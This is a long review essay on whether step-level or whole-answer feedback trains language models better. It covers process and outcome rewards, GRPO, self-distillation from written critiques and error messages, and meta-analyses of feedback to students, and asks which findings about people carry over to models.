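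The proviso fails for a language model because the model's situation is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues concede, in discussing direct preference optimization, that their coverage at the level of tokens essentially reduces to coverage of whole answers. The theorem still holds, but the bound it gives may be useless. The usual guarantees for step rewards depend on the same coefficient and get worse along with it, so this doesn't settle the matter in their favour. The theorem is more informative if one can treat differently worded texts with the same content as one situation. For example, "Sixty are broken" and "60 of them are broken" leave a solver in the same position.

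A second reason for caution is that the step rewards in the theorem add up to the total, whereas a teacher's marks need not. If a teacher marks five steps right, right, wrong, right, right, those marks don't add up to "wrong". Someone who reads the steps can also notice that a correct answer came from two mistakes that cancelled, which can't be learned from a score for the final result. So the theorem shows that splitting a total into portions adds little statistically, but not that marks for valid reasoning are redundant.

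The result extends to preference pairs, but the error bound grows by a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the range of possible total rewards. This factor is about 7 for a range of 1 and about 1,200 for a range of 3. When one answer is far better than another, judges nearly always choose it, so their choices contain little information about how much better it is.

### Problems in which totals teach much less

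In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) then studied learners that collect their own answers during training, as language models do under GRPO. With good coverage, outcome rewards were again almost as good as step rewards. But the group also constructed a family of two-step problems where outcome rewards are far less efficient. If d is the number of unknown quantities in the reward, the number of attempts needed grows with d² when the learner gets a reward after each step, but exponentially in d when it gets only the total.

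The problem has only two steps, so length can't be what makes it hard. The difficulty is that the total reward hides information that the rewards for each step would reveal. Learning from the total becomes as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every action earns the same reward and only actions close to the best earn more. The two findings are consistent, because coverage in such a problem must be exponentially bad. The construction doesn't show whether real reasoning tasks resemble these hard problems.

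Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that length does make it harder to judge early steps from the final result. In Emadi's model of factories and reasoning chains, each later stage blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step, so the evidence in the final result shrinks exponentially with distance. In one worked example, 10,000 outcomes can expose a fault up to about 47 stages before the end if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, and up to 72 stages if it preserves 90%. Sampling more continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones. Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which in this setting worsens exponentially with length.

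How much this matters depends on how fast the signal fades. In the pencil problem the signal hardly fades, since selling 60 pencils leads to 20 dollars almost every time. Emadi's bounds also assume that a fixed policy writes all the answers. During training the later steps improve, which makes early steps easier to judge. In the earlier twenty-step example, a correct first step leads to success 14% of the time when the other steps are 90% reliable, and 83% of the time when they are 99% reliable. Outcome scores may therefore teach the model slowly at first and become more useful as it improves, provided they can produce that early improvement.

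#### The claim of a 6.7-fold gap

In a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that learning from outcomes takes about n ÷ ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, where n is the number of steps. For twenty steps, that is about 6.7 times as many.

The claim applies to training a verifier, which judges finished solutions, not to training the model that writes them. It also requires what Guo calls chain non-redundancy, meaning that two models can produce the same final answers equally often while reasoning differently, which is plausible for language models. The 6.7 is a prediction, while the measured ratio was 4.8, on mathematics problems averaging 14.3 steps. For those problems, the formula gives 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for label errors.

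Even if the claim is right, it doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, as Guo also points out. The theorem holds only "up to polynomial factors", which allows even a factor of n³, and n ÷ ln n is smaller than n. Theorists can ignore a factor of 6.7, but it may matter a lot to a developer who pays for the labels.

The proof, however, doesn't support the formula. Under Guo's bounds, the verifier's error after T examples is at most d × n × ln(T ÷ n) ÷ T with step labels and at least d × n × ln(T) ÷ T without them, where d measures the complexity of the task. Dividing the second bound by the first gives ln(T) ÷ ln(T ÷ n), which is about 1.5 for 10,000 examples and twenty steps and approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. The longer proof in the appendix reaches a different expression, T ÷ log T, from sample sizes that, taken literally, favour outcome labels. The formula is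 therefore still a conjecture, with one measurement of roughly the size it predicts.

Two other theoretical papers compare learning from worked solutions with learning from final answers alone. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that for a broad class of models, the number of worked solutions needed doesn't depend on their length. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) reports that without worked solutions, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to length, though it finds no such general rule for models that choose tokens at random. These gaps probably overstate the value of step marks, because a learner in these papers sees either correct steps or none, whereas a model in group-relative training sees all its own steps and lacks only the marks.

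### Step scores from final results

If final results contain information about the steps, a developer can try to extract it and use it to score each step. This combines step-by-step feedback with the ease of judging only the final result.

The least-squares fit of Jia and colleagues uses one method, known as reward redistribution, which spreads each total over the steps. It works on a fixed collection with good coverage, but Chen and colleagues show that it can fail when the model gathers its own data. If the developer fits the step rewards first and explores afterwards, a wrong estimate can keep the model away from the answers that would correct it, and in the worst case no amount of data helps. Their algorithm avoids this by fitting the step rewards and the estimates of future success together.

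#### Finishing the answer many times

Developers who label steps without a human marker, by having a model finish the solution many times, can also use these completions, or rollouts, to estimate the advantage of a single step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of success from situation s, Q(s, a) is the chance after taking step a, and the step's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose that after step 2 of the pencil solution, half the continuations contain "180" and succeed 90% of the time, and half contain "60" and succeed 2% of the time. The chance of success before step 3 is then 46%, so writing "180" has an advantage of +0.44 and writing "60" has an advantage of −0.44. Steps 4 and 5 of the wrong solution have an advantage of roughly zero because they hardly change the chance of success.

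Jia and colleagues prove that these advantages can serve as process rewards, because the policy that earns the most total advantage also earns the most original reward. Over a whole solution, the changes in the chance of success add up to the final result minus the chance at the start, the same kind of sum as in the toxicity experiment, and that starting chance doesn't depend on what the model writes. The result holds whichever policy completes the partial solutions, though errors in the estimates still matter more when answers are longer or coverage is poor.

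This guarantee doesn't hold when Q itself is the reward, and Jia and colleagues prove that using Q can favour worse policies. For example, suppose one solution's chances of success after each of its three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and another's are 0.3, 0.3 and 1. Adding the chances gives the failed solution 1.8 and the successful one 1.6. If both started at 0.5, adding the advantages, which here are the changes in the chance of success at each step, gives the failed solution −0.5 and the successful one +0.5.

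Running twenty rollouts after each of five steps takes a hundred completions, and an estimate from twenty still has a standard error of about 0.11 when the true chance is 50%. Labels based on rollouts can also differ substantially from a human marker's. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. Of two reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, the one trained on human step labels scored 56.5 and the one trained on labels from rollouts scored 28.9.

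Rollouts may not be possible for agents, which browse websites or run programs over many turns. A developer can restart a text at any word, but can't always restore a website or a database to an earlier state. Zhang shows that without the ability to restore earlier states, a record of text, actions and results may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent's actions always matched some hidden fact and the agent always succeeded. Its record would be consistent with one action being better on average, but also with that action being worse. Agent tasks also run to 100,000 tokens or more, and a single wrong tool call at turn 3 can undermine dozens of good actions after it. Of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey, 31 deal at least partly with agents and 21 with reasoning alone.

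#### Learning to check steps from verdicts

Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, trains a model to check solutions. The checker writes out its reasoning, marks each step of a solution as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks the step marks, but group-relative training applies the advantage computed from this reward to everything the checker wrote, including those marks.

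One attempt at checking the pencil solution might identify 60 as the number of broken pencils, mark step 3 as wrong and reject the answer. Another might mark every step as correct and accept the answer. Only the first receives the reward, so its way of checking becomes more likely.

Fan and colleagues support this with an information bound. The checker's reasoning must contain at least this much information about which steps are correct:

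H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is how uncertain the verdict D is before the checker starts reasoning, given its initial reading R. The second reflects how often its final verdict is wrong. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain even if the correctness of every step, Y, were known. The bound is weaker than it may look, because a checker could satisfy it by writing only "This solution is wrong," without finding the mistake. That verdict alone gives information about the steps, since it implies that at least one of them fails.

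The experiments are more convincing. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised a 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The best earlier reward model in the comparison, which had 72 billion parameters and was trained on automatic step labels, scored 78.3. Two older methods that derive step scores from right-or-wrong labels without written reasoning scored below 30 on the same data. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from a related model of their own, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

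The model started at 60.3, though, so it could already check steps fairly well, and the verdicts mostly sharpened that ability. With a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts kept improving while the step marks improved at first and then got worse. It had apparently learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. On agent tasks the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the checkers still found the first error less than half the time. Agents often fail because they didn't do something, and in those cases there is no wrong step to find.

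Better marks also don't always lead to better choices. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to pick the best of eight solutions, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### What paid step labels still add

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained reward models on both kinds of label and then left one kind out. Their reward model estimates two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks a valid solution, and that it repairs a broken one. The chance v that the solution is valid after step t is

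v_t = v_(t−1) × (1 − break_t) + (1 − v_(t−1)) × repair_t

A step label trains v at that step, while an outcome label directly trains only the last v. Because the last v depends on all the earlier ones, the outcome label also corrects them. The step labels came from people, and the outcome labels came from checks on final answers, which a language model had filtered. Three times as many solutions had outcome labels as had step labels.

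| Labels used to train the reward model | Choosing among finished answers | Guiding a search | Finding the first error | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

The human step labels added almost nothing for choosing among finished answers, but they added 9.6 points for finding errors. The last column is harder to interpret because Gan and colleagues used step scores in that experiment only when all the sampled answers to a problem had failed, which is when group-relative training gets no signal. Ordinary GRPO, without any reward model, reached 63.0. Adding step scores from either kind of label alone lowered that result, and only combining the two kinds raised it.

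Even that gain, an average of 2.4 points over six tests, is fragile because it depends on a single test. The combined method beat ordinary GRPO by 15.6 points on AIME, whose papers have only 15 questions each, but did slightly worse on the other five tests taken together. Step labels may well help most on problems that are too hard for a model to solve by luck, but one small test is weak evidence for that.

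A developer whose problems have checkable answers therefore has little reason to pay people to mark every step of ordinary solutions. Money for step labels is better spent on problems the model always fails and on testing automatic checkers. Fan and colleagues, for example, needed the marked solutions in ProcessBench to see that the weaker model's step marks were getting worse while its verdicts improved.

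The argument for judging the whole answer is weaker for long prose answers. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the holistic reward model predicted people's preferences only slightly better than chance. Repeating a judgement averages out random errors, but if the reward model consistently rewards the wrong thing, more samples only train the policy to produce it.

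## The case that explanation matters more than grain

Marking every step of the pencil solution gives the student five verdicts instead of one. Those verdicts are enough for a student who copied the wrong number by accident, but a student who thinks "the rest" means the broken pencils will reread step 3 and find nothing wrong. The sentence about the broken pencils helps both students, and it would help them almost as much at the bottom of the page as beside the step.

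People who hold this view treat the size of the unit of text that receives feedback as secondary. They argue that a learner can usually find a mistake after understanding the reason for it, but may not understand it just from knowing where it is.

### Verdicts, answers and explanations for students

Experiments on the content of feedback are far more common than direct comparisons of step-level and answer-level feedback. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (2015) combined 70 effects from 40 studies in which a computer responded to each item that a student answered:

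| Feedback on each item | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 |
| The correct answer | 0.32 |
| Elaborated feedback, such as an explanation | 0.49 |

Telling students only whether their answers were right had almost no effect. Explanations had a particularly large advantage on higher-order outcomes, such as applying a rule to a new problem. This fits the argument that explanation matters more than grain, because a student can memorise a corrected answer without understanding it. But individual effect sizes ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, and effects were smaller in primary and high schools.

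Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, ranked the types of feedback with a network meta-analysis of 163 effects from 77 experiments. Elaborated feedback most likely ranked first for both recall and transfer, and verdicts were the weakest type. A network meta-analysis combines direct comparisons with indirect ones. For example, if explanations beat no feedback by 0.5 in some experiments, and verdicts beat no feedback by 0.1 in others, the indirect estimate for explanations over verdicts is 0.4.

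Indirect estimates can mislead, as they did in VanLehn's comparison of step-based and substep-based tutoring. The two meta-analyses also cover the same kind of software and probably share many experiments, so they are not independent evidence.

Single experiments don't always show the pattern. In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned students at a Dutch institute of higher education to three groups. One received correct answers with explanations immediately, another received the same feedback later, and the third was only told later whether its answers were right. The type of feedback had no significant effect on final test scores.

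Wisniewski and colleagues found the steepest differences:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | Confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 69% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 81% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 74% |

They conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains. But the figure of 0.99 is weak support for explanations in particular, because it rests on 42 effects that vary widely, and the publication bias in the journal articles may have inflated it.

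The categories also don't match the three types in the earlier table. A reward need not contain a verdict on the work, and corrective feedback combines verdicts with correct answers. Their methods section defines high-information feedback as also including help with self-regulation, such as monitoring one's attention or motivation, but they write in their discussion that it includes such help only "sometimes". The sentence about the broken pencils might therefore not qualify as high-information feedback, and some of the 0.99 may come from teaching students to manage their own work.

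None of these analyses tests grain alone. In the computer-based studies of 2015, every message concerned one item, so grain did not vary. The results show that content matters at that grain, but showing that it matters *more* than grain also requires an estimate of grain's effect. The best available estimate is VanLehn's 0.40 advantage for step-based over answer-based tutoring, which is based on only two effects. The gap between verdicts and explanations is 0.44, practically the same.

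Each figure reflects both grain and explanation to some degree, because step-based tutors give hints as well as marks, and an explanation usually reveals where the mistake is. Verdicts may also help more when they apply to smaller units. In the study of chemistry students, feedback on correctness was associated with faster learning, so the effect size of 0.05 for verdicts on whole items may not apply to verdicts on steps.

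### How a written comment changes a model

A training algorithm needs numbers, and a comment reduced to −1 no longer contains a reason. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using the comment itself. Language models can often already give a better answer with a comment in their input, and self-distillation trains them to give that answer without the comment.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). On the pencil problem it would work like this:

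1. The model answers the question and writes in step 3 that the shop sells 60 pencils.
2. Someone comments: "Sixty is the number of broken pencils; the shop sells the ones that are left."
3. The developer puts the question and the comment into the model's input and runs the model over its original answer again. It writes nothing new, but at each position it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the comment.
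4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the comment towards its probabilities with the comment.

The model with the comment is the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The advantage of a token is the difference between their log-probabilities:

A = log p(token | question, comment, text so far) − log p(token | question, text so far)

Suppose the comment changes the probabilities as follows:

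| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "240" in step 1 | 97% | 98% | +0.01 |
| "60" in step 3 | 60% | 5% | −2.48 |
| "180" in step 3 | 30% | 90% | +1.10 |

Step 1 hardly changes, while "60" becomes much less probable in step 3. "180" becomes more probable even though the model never wrote it. Group-relative training can reinforce "180" only after a sampled answer has contained it and succeeded.

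The full training loss adds up the differences between student and teacher over all positions:

loss = Σ_t KL(student's probabilities at t ‖ teacher's probabilities at t)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Each update holds the teacher fixed and moves the student towards it. Between updates, the teacher slowly follows the student. When Hübotter and colleagues let it follow immediately, training eventually broke down.

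A comment doesn't have to say where the mistake is. In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the comment is "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities drop at the part of the code that sets the end of the range. The comment on the whole answer becomes a local training signal because the model matches it to the relevant code. This supports the view that explaining a mistake matters more than marking its location, at least for a model that can use the explanation.

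### Learning from error messages

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. The feedback was automatic. If one of the model's attempts at a problem had succeeded, the teacher received that solution. Otherwise it received the error message or the failed test, for example a division by zero with the line number and the input that caused it. The baseline was an improved version of GRPO, which learned only from whether the program passed.

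Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Half of the tests used for scoring had also supplied feedback during training, so the scores partly reflect practice on those tests.

To find out which feedback mattered, the researchers varied what the teacher saw:

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
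|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, the student reached 39.9% after 60 training steps, no better than GRPO's 41.2% after 80. The large gain came from combining error messages with correct solutions. An error message explains little, since it describes how the program failed and seldom why. Even so, these results support written feedback less strongly than the headline comparison suggests. SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use, by 70.2% to 66.6%, where the only written feedback was the model's own successful answers.

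Another experiment came close to separating content from grain. Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages of all the tokens in an answer and gave every token that average, so the training signal was as coarse as GRPO's. This version still did significantly better than GRPO. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further, and using advantages for many possible next tokens at each position gave the best results. Rich feedback therefore helped even without finer credit assignment, which added to the gain.

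However, the experiment varied the grain of the training signal, while the grain of the feedback was the same in all three versions. The coarse version may also have outperformed GRPO for a reason unrelated to explanation. When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO provides no training signal, but the coarse version's averaged advantages can still differ between the attempts.

That difference matters most on problems that the model almost never solves. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine problems on which 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, and trained the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping earlier feedback in the input without training. At the start, even the teacher almost never solved these problems, so its comments on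 failed attempts must have been useful before it could produce a solution. On eight of the 19 problems in the wider test, however, sampling from the unchanged model took fewer attempts on average than SDPO.

#### The effect of model size

A model can learn from a comment only if it can use the information in that comment. SDPO's lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and grew with model size. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

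*A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) proposed a simple way to predict the gain from training, using how much more accurate the model was with the extra text in its input before any training. The researchers measured this initial gap on LiveCodeBench for six versions of the input, including a control with no extra text, general advice, feedback, hints, and feedback combined with solutions. For Qwen3-8B, the gap explained 95% of the variation in the final gain, and each point of gap corresponded to about 1.5 points of gain. The relationship was similar across four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

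If this is right, the type of feedback matters only insofar as it helps the particular model. But six versions and four sizes are few data points to base a law on, and the table above contains an exception. Adding error messages to successful solutions barely changed the teacher's accuracy, from 42.4% to 42.5%, but raised the student's from 42.6% to 48.3%. A model can evidently learn something from feedback that the teacher's initial accuracy doesn't reflect.

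### Learning from a larger model's critiques

Error messages are very different from a teacher's comments. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used written critiques from Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times the size of the learner, Llama-3.1-8B. They aimed to improve the learner's first attempts, which it makes without a critique.

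In this form of self-distillation, the learner reads the critique and writes a second answer. Training then makes good second answers more likely when the learner is given only the question. A second answer counts as good if it scores above the average first answer. Suppose one of four first answers is correct, and all four second answers are. Each second answer then has an advantage of +0.75, which is its score of 1 minus the first-answer average of 0.25. If the baseline were the second-answer average of 1, every advantage would be zero and the learner would gain nothing from the critique.

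Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the learner to predict the critique itself, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives first-attempt results, as percentages except in the last row:

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, with critique and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
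| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME24, after training on DAPO | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories, scored 1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. GRPO with critique and revision used the same kind of critiques and trained the learner to use them, but it didn't teach the learner to manage without them. On those two puzzles, its first attempts were no better than those of GRPO without critiques.

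Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Studies of students have made a similar comparison between verdicts and explanations, with a similar result. Both kinds of message in the experiment covered the whole answer, but a critique can also name the faulty step and supply information from the larger model that the learner lacks. The experiment therefore shows the value of the whole critique, of which the reasons are only one part.

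A later study of agents, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), combined the two methods and found that each improved the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the environment's responses without self-distillation did worse at its tasks than before training.

### When a correct solution is the wrong feedback

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback that led to the right answer: a complete correct solution and a critique that, unlike the solution, followed the learner's own reasoning. If content were all that mattered, the complete solution should be excellent feedback. A larger model, given the correct solution, wrote the critique by copying the learner's steps up to the first mistake, correcting that step and finishing the solution in the learner's style.

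On 30 test problems with 12 attempts each, the learner, Qwen3-1.7B, got 129 of 360 answers right after training with the critiques and 110 after training with the reference solutions. It got 71 right after training with GRPO, which used only verdicts. The critiques' lead of 19 answers over the reference solutions is small for a test of 30 problems. Kara and Ersoy chose each method's best checkpoint on the same problems, which inflates all three scores.

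Their analysis of individual answers suggests why the fit mattered. A reference solution words even correct steps differently from the learner, so the teacher made nearly all of the learner's tokens less probable. With the critique, the penalties clustered around the mistake. The critique's wording also mattered. Calling a step correct without repeating it still lowered the probability of its tokens. Quoting a mistake in full before correcting it made the mistake more probable, apparently because models tend to copy text from their input. These results favour local feedback, since the learner gained more from information about the right answer when it was tied to the learner's own steps.

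Complete solutions can even do harm. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the full solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%, and its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 183 per answer to 9.

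Such a large gap should produce a large gain under the predictive law, but self-distillation with full solutions lowered the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition outside the training set, by about 40%. GRPO raised that score slightly. Self-distillation also stayed below GRPO on the training problems. Kim and colleagues argue that a teacher that has the solution doesn't need to check its work, so the student learns to sound certain without knowing the answer. Leaving the reasoning out of the solutions reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

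The feedback in that study consisted of solutions. Critiques that reveal less may be safer, but the result still contradicts the rule that more information always leads to more learning. Students may face a related problem if detailed feedback leaves them less able to work without it.

### Comments from people, and a missing comparison

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to messages that real users wrote after a chatbot's answer. In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, while an unrelated next message changes almost nothing.

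The researchers trained the models on 14,000 conversations from a collection weighted towards chats in which users complained or asked for changes. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on every test, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The results show that a model can learn from ordinary human comments, but not how much the reasons in those comments contributed, because the researchers didn't train a model on the same complaints with the reasons removed.

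A direct test of the argument would take the same human critique and vary its grain and its reasons separately:

| | Without the reason | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole answer | "This solution is wrong." | "This solution treats the broken pencils as the ones for sale." |
| On the step | "Step 3 is wrong." | "Step 3 treats the broken pencils as the ones for sale." |

The difference between the rows would measure the effect of grain, and the difference between the columns would measure the effect of explanation. The experiment could also show whether giving a reason makes the location unnecessary. None of the studies above ran all four conditions with human critiques. The text-span study by CH-Wang and colleagues collected highlights and reasons together but didn't test them separately.

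The test would work best on long answers, because in a five-line solution, explaining the error also reveals which step is wrong. All four versions would also have to leave out the correct answer, because in the computer-based studies of students, adding it accounted for more than half of the difference in effect between a verdict and an explanation.

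## The case that findings about people do not carry over to models

The cases for local feedback and for explanation both use experiments on students as evidence about models. Sceptics object that an effect carries over to a new kind of learner only if that learner has the mechanism that causes it. Suppose a teacher writes "Careless again!" beside step 3 of the pencil solution. One student checks the line out of annoyance, and another gives up. Both reactions depend on how it feels to be called careless. A training algorithm that converts the comment into −1 only makes step 3 less probable.

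The sceptics argue that studies of students can't be used to work out which kind of feedback will work best on models, unless the same mechanism operates in both. They don't deny that feedback works on models.

### Feedback that makes people worse

Feedback often makes people perform worse. Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that feedback lowered it.

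Chance can't explain so many negative results. Each effect is based on about 39 observations on average. If every experiment were that size and the true effect were always 0.41, only about 10% of the results would fall below zero. Kluger and DeNisi also ruled out negative feedback as the cause of the harm, since news of failure and news of success had similar effects on average.

They proposed instead that feedback moves a person's attention between the details of the task, the task as a whole and the self. A student who gets the pencil problem wrong might think about what "the rest" refers to, about getting the problem right, or about being bad at maths. Thoughts about the self use up mental resources the task needs and bring emotions that interfere with it. Feedback should therefore work less well as attention moves from the task towards the self. In line with this, feedback containing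 praise or destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback without either.

In *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter account published two years later, Kluger and DeNisi note that their theory mostly concerns motivation and does not cover learning processes. It therefore deals mainly with the part of responding to feedback that a language model seems least likely to share with a student.

### Which parts could apply to a model

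One part of the theory has a clear counterpart in training. Kluger and DeNisi assume that people compare feedback with a goal and act on the gap. The advantage in reinforcement learning is also a gap, between an answer's score and the expected score.

But they also assume that attention is limited, so that a gap changes behaviour only if the person attends to it. A weight update applies every nonzero advantage, whether the comment behind the score was kind, insulting or mistaken, and self-esteem plays no part in it. The component of language models called attention is a calculation that weights earlier tokens, and it has little in common with attention in the psychologists' sense.

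Feedback to a person can fail at several stages before the person acts on it. In *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, Daumiller and Meyer (2026) describe how the learner notices, reads, interprets and accepts the feedback before deciding whether to act on it. A weight update has none of these stages, so advice on getting students to read and accept comments does not apply to it.

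A model that reads feedback in its context is more like a student, because it can fail to use what it reads. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models had up to ten tries at each question and got written feedback after every wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. It had the correct answer and sometimes the full solution, but was not supposed to reveal the answer. All the models, including Llama 4 and Claude 3.7, stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that full use of the feedback would have given them. On AIME problems, the best ones ended 15 to 25% short of that accuracy.

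Another model then judged why Claude 3.7 never solved some of the problems. Depending on the test, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear, correct feedback. Newer models may do better.

Neither the model's confidence in its first answer nor its likely familiarity with the subject predicted whether feedback would help, though these are the usual explanations for stubbornness in people. The cause of the model's apparent stubbornness is still unknown, so there is little reason to expect that methods for getting students to accept criticism would work on models.

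### Mechanisms that don't involve the self

Much of feedback's effect on people does not depend on self-esteem. Whether a finding carries over to models depends on the mechanism behind it and on whether the model trains on the feedback or only reads it.

| Mechanism | When training changes the weights | When the model reads feedback in its context |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the error | Present if the training method can use it | Present |
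| Credit assignment | Present, but works by comparing many answers | Present, and works by reasoning about one answer |
| Exploration | Limited to answers the model already gives sometimes | Present but unreliable |
| Motivation | Absent | No clear counterpart |
| Forgetting | Comes from later training, not from time | Complete once the text is gone |
| Prior knowledge | Present, with a different pattern | Present |

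The benefit of information about the error carries over most clearly from people to models. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert an error into each, for example by changing a condition in a program from "True" to "False". They then asked Qwen3-8B to improve the altered answers. It repaired 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that there was a problem, 66% when told what the problem was and 81% when told how to fix it. Students also learn least when told only whether their answer is right. When feedback is used to update a model's weights, however, the extra detail helps only if the training method can use it, as self-distillation can and training on a single reward can't.

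Students and training algorithms solve the problem of credit assignment differently. A student rereads one solution and thinks about it, while GRPO compares many solutions without interpreting any of them. VanLehn's point about long chains of inferences therefore applies only to the student, although longer answers also make credit assignment harder for the algorithm. Marking steps could help both, but the size of the benefit in tutoring studies is almost no evidence of its size in training. A model that reads "wrong" in its context, however, has to search a single solution for the error, as a student does.

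Students and models differ more in how they explore after a failure. A student who is told an answer is wrong can drop that approach and invent another. In group-relative training, a group of eight attempts that all fail produces no update, so the model remains as likely as before to write a wrong answer such as "60". Methods that do penalise these failures make "60" less probable, but much of the probability it loses goes to the answer that was already next most likely, which may also be wrong.

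Telling a model that its answer is wrong doesn't reliably lead it to the right one. On multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues found that models often stuck to one or two options after being told they were wrong, although they could have found the right answer by elimination. Accuracy rose when the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded those the model had already tried, but it still fell short of the target.

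A weight update involves no motivation, so praise can't make a model complacent. Praise can still be a poor training signal, as Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) found in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning*, which used very small models trained on speech to children. When they rewarded the kinds of sentence that caregivers respond to warmly, for example with "that's amazing!", the share of grammatical sentences fell by three to four percentage points. Rewarding sentences whose structure caregivers tend to reuse raised it by six to eight points.

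Caregivers praise children for many things besides grammar, and the reward reinforced whatever they praised, including longer sentences with more room for mistakes. The result resembles Kluger and DeNisi's finding about praise but has a different cause, since no ego was involved. A model can therefore show the same effect as people without sharing the mechanism, but in that case the studies of people gave no good reason to predict the effect.

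A comment's tone might also affect a model that reads it, because the model learned from text in which people react to tone. The model would then be imitating motivated people, and that imitation may not work the way motivation does.

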